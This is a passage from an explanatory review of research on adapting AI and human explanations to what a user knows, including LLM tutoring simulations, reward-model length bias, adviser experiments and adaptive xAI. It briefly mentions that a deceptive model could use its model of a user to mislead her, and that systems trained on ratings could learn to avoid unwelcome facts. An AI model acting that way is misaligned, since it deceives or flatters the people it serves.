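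| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.75 | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 5.25 | 4.50 | 7.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.50 | 5.50 | 7.75 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 7.75 | 6.75 | 6.00 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8.00 | 6.00 | 5.75 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best for advanced users but ranked sixth for how much novices learned. DeepSeek V4 taught novices the most, with a gain of 15.5 steps against Gemini 3.1 Pro's 13.2, but it also overloaded them more (0.945 against 0.875). Advanced users gained less than one step per conversation from every model, so the models' rankings for these users' knowledge gain depend on tenths of a step.

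### What the simulation leaves out

KnowSim has no state for a false belief. A user who is "struggling" with a unit makes mistakes about it, but one good explanation always helps if she has the prerequisites. KnowSim may therefore make the applicant's mistake about her store card look easier to correct than it is.

The simulated users also engaged with more of a mathematics problem than people did (71 to 78% of its units, compared with 48 to 56%), because people skip ideas that don't seem relevant. The simulated users don't get bored or frustrated either, which may be why KnowSim predicts advanced users' preferences less well.

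Lee and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning, which might have helped them work out what a user knew. Newer models are now in use, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the test on them, so the rankings may well be out of date. The failure pattern is likely to last longer because it appeared across nine models from several companies, but that also needs testing.

### Do users want the answers that teach them?

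In KnowSim's mathematics sessions, participants took a test before and after each conversation. As in the exercise study, their ratings were a poor guide to how much they learned. Those who rated their conversations higher tended to learn slightly less (a correlation of −0.27). Lee and colleagues found the same tendency among novices and intermediate users, so it doesn't arise only because advanced users had little left to learn.

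*Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) examined 25,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The assistant answered at a proficient or expert level in 77% of them, and users tended to have a better experience when it did, whatever their own level. Answers below the user's level made the experience worse, especially for complex tasks. A company that judged its assistant by satisfaction alone would have reason to give novices answers that are too advanced for them.

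### Does training reward long answers?

Lee and colleagues blame all-at-once answers on training that includes reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people usually pick the longer answer, the language model will learn to write long answers.

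People prefer longer answers, but the difference in length can be small. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analysed, chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites 2024 research which found that training greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the data.

Two methods that weakened the link between length and reward also made reward models worse at predicting people's choices. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, their failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people favoured the longer answer. Sometimes the longer answer is better, and a correction that ignores the question can't adjust for those cases.

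Reward models also differ in how they treat length. The one examined in *PIKA* (2025) chose the longest of five answers 31% of the time, compared with 20% if length made no difference. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, using right and wrong answers in concise and wordy versions. One of them, DeBERTa, picked the right answer 84% of the time when it was the wordy one and 50% when it was concise. The other four did 7.5 to 25 percentage points better when the right answer was concise. Developers can test for the problem directly with a set of real comparisons in *BiasReducer* (2026) in which people rejected the longer or more heavily formatted answer.

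The preference for length is stronger in ratings of explanations than in the choices between chatbot answers. In the film study by Wardatzky and colleagues, longer explanations got higher ratings from people (a correlation of 0.46) and from language models acting as judges (0.51). Explanations that were harder to read also scored higher. But the shortest kind was about one sentence long and mentioned little of what the viewer had watched, so people may have been responding to the reasons given more than to the length.

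Training can push models towards long answers, but the effect is often modest, and some reward models now favour shorter ones. Training's effect on length probably can't explain all the redundancy that KnowSim found. The comparisons have a more basic weakness if they record which answer someone chose but not what that person already knew, because the reward model then learns one standard for everybody. If an answer leaves out the three-loan rule because the loan officer knows it, a rater who doesn't know the rule will think the answer is incomplete. Rahman and colleagues similarly argue that this kind of training produces models that moderately satisfy many users rather than fully satisfying any one of them.

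### Teaching users about the model itself

A language model may also have to explain its own behaviour. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that it do this as a teacher would. During a conversation, the model would track what the user understands about it and what confuses her, then use this to decide what to explain next. Without this record, it would have to guess what she needs, which they say depends on "luck or verbosity".

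The record could be as simple as a note that the user said she didn't know a term, or as detailed as a graph of what she understands. In one example, a chess program has a concept that no human player has. It learns from conversation that a grandmaster understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, and it sets him puzzles just beyond his current ability.

Kim and colleagues give only hypothetical examples, and they acknowledge that the method relies on a cooperative model. A deceptive model could use its information about the user to mislead her, so they think methods that inspect a model's internal workings may be more suitable for high-stakes uses. They also note that the method is hard to evaluate, because the user's replies are part of it and every conversation goes differently.

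Current self-explanations don't teach people much about a model. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answers to altered versions of the questions. They based some of the alterations on Grice's maxims. For the maxim of quantity, for example, they changed "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?" to vary the strength of the claim.

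| | Without GPT-4's explanation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The explanations made people much more confident but only slightly more accurate. Language models that made the same kind of prediction improved far more, by 15 to 32 percentage points on average, so models are a poor substitute for people in tests like this.

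Participants' comments suggest why the gains were small. An explanation helped when it stated a rule that they could apply to the new question, but helped less when the question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered. One participant couldn't tell whether GPT-4 would still answer that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737 once the conditions had changed. In a conversation of the kind Kim and colleagues propose, the participant could have asked, and the question would have shown the model which part of its reasoning the explanation had failed to convey.

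## Do fitted explanations help people, and what happens when the estimate is wrong?

A user model is worth building only if it leads to better explanations and the harm from its mistakes doesn't outweigh the benefit. Experiments with human advisers give the clearest evidence on both points, because the researchers could control what each adviser believed about the person asking.

### Advisers who can see what the other person knows

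Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl (2004), in *Can Experts Benefit from Information about a Layperson's Knowledge*, studied 60 pairs of students. In each pair, a computer science student answered questions from a layperson, who was a student of psychology or the humanities. Wittwer (2005), in *Improving Instructional Explanations in Netbased Communication Between Experts and Laypersons*, describes the procedure. The layperson typed six prepared questions, such as what an FTP server is, and could then ask as many more as they liked. Laypeople tried to answer the six questions themselves before and after the exchange.

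The laypeople had also taken a test of computer and internet knowledge. Some experts saw the layperson's real results on screen, including how well the layperson understood two technical terms relevant to each question. Others saw either no results or those of a random earlier participant.

| What the expert saw | Layperson's answers before (0–3) | Answers after (0–3) | Further questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
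| Real results | 0.46 | 1.97 | 2.15 |
| No results | 0.68 | 1.66 | 4.35 |
| Someone else's results | 0.58 | 1.37 | 4.70 |

When experts saw the real results, laypeople learned more and asked about half as many questions. Laypeople whose experts saw random results learned least, which suggests that the real results did more than remind experts to think about their reader. However, the researchers tested for a trend across all three groups, so the random group may not really have done worse than the group whose experts saw no results. The benefit of real results may also be smaller than it looks, because the group with real results started with the lowest scores and had more room to improve. It gained 0.53 points more than the group with no results but finished only 0.31 points ahead.

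How the experts used the results is less clear. They wrote somewhat longer explanations for people who knew less (a correlation of −0.32), but Wittwer found no substantial link between how much people knew and the number of examples or technical terms. He suggests the experts may have considered, for each term, whether the layperson would already know it.

### Which mistake does more harm?

Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl (2008), in *Is underestimation less detrimental than overestimation?*, deliberately misled some of the experts about how much the laypeople they were advising knew. They used 45 pairs and the same six questions, but chose only laypeople with middling knowledge, so that they could plausibly present it as higher or lower. A third of the experts saw accurate ratings of the layperson's knowledge, and the others saw ratings two points too high or too low on a six-point scale.

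| Average | Accurate rating | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained by the layperson (out of 18) | 8.47 | 6.23 | 6.37 |
| Questions about something the expert had written | 0.67 | 2.40 | 0.87 |
| Questions asking for further information | 0.73 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| Technical terms in the expert's answers | 15.6 | 19.9 | 11.1 |
| Words per explanation | 113 | 113 | 110 |

Learning fell by about a quarter whether the experts overestimated or underestimated what laypeople knew. Laypeople whom the experts overestimated had trouble understanding the answers and often asked what something meant. Those whom the experts underestimated had little trouble but tended to ask for more information, though this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

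The word counts suggest why underrating people did so much harm. Experts who thought the layperson knew little still wrote about the same amount, so basic facts replaced more advanced ones that the layperson could have learned. Repeating what someone knows should do less harm in a letter that has room for the extra facts without cutting others.

The experiment was too small to show which mistake is worse. With 15 pairs in each condition, the margin of error on the difference between the two mistakes' effects is about two points, roughly as large as the harm either one did. The researchers measured learning and counted questions, but did not measure satisfaction.

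Asking questions didn't make up for a wrong estimate. Laypeople who got badly fitted answers asked at least twice as many questions as the others and still learned less. Even those who asked most averaged fewer than four questions over six topics. Wittwer and colleagues cite Graesser and McMahen's account, in which a person who asks a question has to notice a problem, put it into words and decide that asking is worthwhile. Moore and Swartout's plan to repair failed explanations through follow-up questions depends on users doing all of this.

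### Do adaptive programs do better than fixed ones?

The results for software are more mixed. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) cite *A Study on the Benefits and Drawbacks of Adaptivity in AI-generated Explanations* (Robrecht, Rothgänger and Kopp, 2023) as evidence that adaptive explanations can improve understanding but take longer, which may leave people less satisfied.

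*Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* compared SNAPE-PM, the program that explains a board game, with a version that tracked only the user's knowledge and one that didn't adapt. Users understood more when the explanation adapted to them. The paper also reports a benefit from tracking attentiveness and other features as well as knowledge.

Other studies found no clear advantage for adaptive explanations. Mindlin and colleagues cite Axelsson and Skantze's work on an art-presenting robot as evidence that adaptive explanations don't consistently beat fixed ones. In a student project at Delft with 40 participants, Ibanez compared adaptive and fixed explanations from a robot. Making the explanations more abstract did not necessarily help people supervise the robot or make them trust it more. A study of that size could easily miss a modest effect.

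These programs adapted different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Making an explanation more abstract doesn't add a fact the user lacks.

People can also learn from talking with a language model. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues, 2025) tested people's understanding of a topic before and after such a conversation. The models sometimes asked questions to check what the person understood, which kept people engaged and could improve their understanding. But the models had only a limited ability to follow what someone currently understood and adjust to it, a weakness KnowSim also found with simulated users.

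### Does it help to let users choose?

A system can let the user choose from a list of questions instead of estimating what she doesn't know. Mindlin and colleagues tested this with a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One group of participants got a report with every available explanation of each prediction. The other group got the same kinds of explanation only by clicking on questions, such as which attributes mattered most or what would happen if one of them changed. Both groups then predicted the model's output without help.

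People who chose their own questions predicted the model's behaviour significantly better (p = 0.004), although the report left nothing out. They didn't feel they understood the model better, and they weren't more confident, so asking people how well they understood would have missed the benefit.

The researchers recruited 200 people but analysed only 107. They excluded, among others, people who justified their final answers with a meaningless attribute planted as an attention check. Some of those people may have been paying attention but misunderstood the model, so the result may not hold for the users who struggle most.

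Users also weren't good judges of which questions helped. Those who asked more about individual attributes tended to understand the model better (a correlation of 0.51). Yet both the best and the worst performers rated the "what if this changed?" answers as the least useful. The best performers usually began by asking which attributes mattered most, while the worst more often started with a single attribute. A system could therefore suggest an order for the questions and still let users choose.

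In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit. They argue that many earlier studies gave the interactive group more information, which could by itself explain why that group learned more. In their experiment, 64 people studied examples of what would have changed a program's decision, and everyone could generate new examples. One group also controlled the settings, for instance by excluding an attribute. The settings varied at random for a second group and stayed fixed for a third.

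Letting people control the settings improved neither their understanding nor their satisfaction. Those with control found the task the most demanding and frustrating, and those with random settings spent the longest on each case. Those with fixed settings mistakenly thought they understood the most.

Unequal information doesn't seem to explain Mindlin's result, because the fixed report in that study contained all the explanations. The type of choice may matter more. A user shows what she wants to know by picking a question, but to adjust a setting she has to learn how it works and already have an idea to test.

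Earlier studies that Kölmel and colleagues review also show that understanding and satisfaction do not always improve together. Cheng and colleagues found in 2019 that sliders improved people's understanding of a program for student applications but took them more time. Bove and colleagues found in 2022 that an interactive display of insurance prices made people more satisfied but did not improve their understanding.

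### Noticing when an assistant is wrong

A good explanation should also help people reject bad advice. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a driving simulator. At each junction, an assistant suggested a turn and gave a reason, but about 30% of its suggestions were wrong. Participants had learned that an irrelevant reason, such as the weather, meant the suggestion was wrong.

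The reason could be a sentence, a picture with highlighted areas or a decision tree. In a preliminary study of 30 people, sentences were the most popular, and people accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with pictures. But people did not perform best with the format they personally preferred.

Silva and colleagues therefore built a program that tracked which explanation formats each person liked and which helped them avoid mistakes. It favoured the formats the person liked when it predicted that they would turn the right way, and the more helpful formats when it predicted a mistake. In the main study of 60 people, participants accepted wrong advice less often with this program than when formats were chosen at random (p = 0.03) or by preference alone (p = 0.02). Participants rated the preference-only version higher during the drive but apparently lower afterwards.

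However, the balanced program did no better than giving everyone sentences. The 60 participants were spread over four comparisons, so small differences would have been hard to detect. The program's advantage is that a designer can use it without first finding out which format suits the task.

The program also needed the correct turn in order to predict whether someone would miss it, and an assistant with that information could simply recommend the turn. Since the program changed only the format, the study doesn't show whether leaving out facts a user knows would help her catch errors.

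### When explainers judge by their own knowledge

Explainers who know little about a user tend to assume that the user shares their knowledge. Wittwer reviews several examples, including mobile phone experts who underestimated how long novices would take to complete an unfamiliar task and tutors who overestimated how completely their students understood.

Learning a fact can make people worse at estimating how many novices know it. Over several rounds, Tullis and Feder (2022) had people study trivia questions and estimate what percentage of novices would know each answer. When participants had to answer each question before estimating, studying made their estimates less accurate overall and less useful for telling well-known facts from obscure ones. Getting people to rely less on their own knowledge did not improve their estimates.

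A general rule to assume less knowledge wouldn't solve the problem, because experts can also underestimate what people know. Bromme, Rambow and Nückles found that computer experts underestimated how many laypeople knew common technical terms. Giving explainers information about the particular person works better, as the experiment with 60 pairs showed, if the information is accurate.

Information about what users know may still miss a fact that the explainer takes for granted. A bank could test applicants on interest rates and credit scores without asking whether a store card is a loan, because its staff find the answer obvious. To find these gaps, the bank could ask a sample of refused applicants to explain the decision in their own words and look for common mistakes.

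Tutors and advisers generally don't notice when a layperson has something wrong, according to earlier research described in *Diagnosis and repair?* by Jucks, Brummernhenrich and colleagues. When they do notice, they often state the correct fact without saying what was wrong with the layperson's belief. In two studies of online medical counselling, the paper found that experts tended not to address misconceptions.

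### Gaps that users don't notice

A common safeguard for short explanations is to offer details on request. Mindlin's experiment supports this. A list of ready-made questions also saves users from having to put a problem into words, but they still have to realise they need more detail.

In *Comparing the Use of an Online Expert Health Network*, workers looked up answers to questions about health and safety at work. Of those who used a network of experts, 62% gave correct answers, compared with 19% of those who used their usual sources, mostly websites they found through Google. In both groups, people thought their information was equally complete whether their answers were right or wrong.

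Knowing that an expert understands something can also make people feel that they understand it. In *You Understand, So I Understand*, participants rated their own understanding of scientific information at 3.11 on average when they read that scientists understood it, and at 2.70 when they read that scientists didn't. They also felt better able to explain the information when they read that scientists understood it. A bank's letter could have a similar effect by mentioning that specialists had reviewed the application.

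One remedy is to ask users to explain something back. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments by Rozenblit and Keil in which people rated how well they understood how everyday objects, such as zips and can openers, work, and lowered their ratings after writing step-by-step explanations of some of them. People overestimated their understanding more for causal mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Explanations of decisions are probably closer to mechanisms, because users have to see how the reasons led to the result.

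A bank could use this method by asking the applicant, "What would you need to do before applying again?" If she answers that she needs a higher salary, the bank learns of a gap in her knowledge that she hasn't noticed. The question takes time and may make her feel less competent, as in the exercise study, so a bank might ask it only when a misunderstanding would have serious consequences. Rozenblit and Keil's method makes people more realistic about how much they understand but doesn't tell them what they lack, so the bank would still have to supply the missing fact.

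### Explanations that persuade without informing

People may follow an explanation because they trust its source. *Making Expert Decisions Easier to Fathom* separated experts' decisions in a visual recognition task from their explanations. Untrained participants did better than chance with the explanation alone, and better still with the decision alone. Adding the explanation to the decision didn't help further. The researchers suggest that people followed the expert and didn't make the effort to use the explanation. Following the expert works well when the expert is right, but it gives people no way to notice mistakes.

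*Explanation Singularity of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Information Matters, 2026) reports that explanations make people more willing to adopt AI-generated information only if the explanations are relevant enough, and that the required relevance is lower for important medical tasks than for everyday ones. The article attributes this difference to people being more willing to process information when a task matters. A less relevant explanation may therefore be enough to persuade people where a mistake would do the most harm.

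Ratings of an explanation may partly depend on who reads it. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, doctors who weren't specialists in the task rated advice 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale when it came with marks on the image. Specialists rated it 0.11 points higher, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two groups is small and could be due to chance.

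Ratings can also depend on whether people like the advice. In *Lay Evaluation of Financial Experts*, participants' average rating of an adviser's authority was 3.07 when he advised against taking a loan, and between 3.85 and 4.03 when he recommended postponing the loan, taking a small one or taking a large one. A system that learned from such ratings could start to avoid unwelcome facts.

To guard against this, a developer can judge explanations by what people do after reading them, including when the system is wrong. Silva and colleagues, for example, counted how often people accepted bad advice. A bank could check whether refused applicants know which debts to repay before it asks whether they liked the letter.

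### Two accounts of one decision

People can't easily compare explanations that differ from person to person. Suppose the bank refuses two friends under the three-loan rule and fits each letter to what that friend had expected. One letter says salary can't offset the rule, and the other says the rule is new. Both letters are true, but if the friends compare them, they may think the bank judged one on her income and the other on when she applied.

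An auditor looking for discrimination has the same problem, because differences between the letters could come from the decisions or from what the bank assumed each applicant knew. The assumptions can also be unfair. If the bank assumes that older applicants know its rules, it will give them less information, and nobody will be able to see the pattern from a single letter.

The bank could keep a full record for each short letter, with the same list of reasons in the same order for everyone. The record would also show which reasons the letter left out and what the bank had assumed about the applicant. The friends could then see that the bank used the same rule in both cases, and the auditor could check whether some groups received less information than others.

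None of these experiments tested such a record. The nearest equivalent is the report in Mindlin's experiment, and people learned less from it than from choosing their own questions. A full record is therefore probably better as a backup than as the explanation. A simpler safeguard would be to state the deciding rule in every letter and adapt only the rest. Applicants who already know the rule would have to read one extra sentence.

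### The user model as personal data

A user model is also a set of personal data. In both adviser experiments, laypeople took a knowledge test without knowing that the expert would see the results. The researchers had a good reason, since knowing this might have changed how people behaved in the conversation. A bank would find it harder to justify assessing its customers' knowledge without telling them.

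Some user models are also hard for the user to inspect. Silva's program learned a set of numbers for each driver to help predict her next turn, but she couldn't tell from them what the program had learned about her. SNAPE-PM labels its estimates in understandable terms, but it infers a user's mental load partly from how she types, and few people would expect their typing to reveal that.

A system can limit the data by storing only what it needs for the explanation. The bank only needs to know whether the applicant understands a few facts about loans, and it could delete its estimate once her case is closed. The system can also show the user its estimate and let her correct it.

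Nückles and Stürz came close to testing this in an experiment. They gave experts laypeople's ratings of their own computer knowledge instead of test results. According to Wittwer, the laypeople learned significantly more than a group whose experts saw no ratings, and they wrote back half as often. So information that users supply can improve explanations, at least when it concerns their general level of knowledge. The experiment didn't test whether people would find and correct mistakes in an estimate that a system had inferred.

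Showing users an estimate of what they know has the same weakness as asking them, because they can't correct a mistake they share with the system. The bank should therefore show the applicant its specific assumption, "You know that your store card counts as a loan". If she didn't know this, she could correct the estimate, and she would also have learned the fact the bank was about to leave out.
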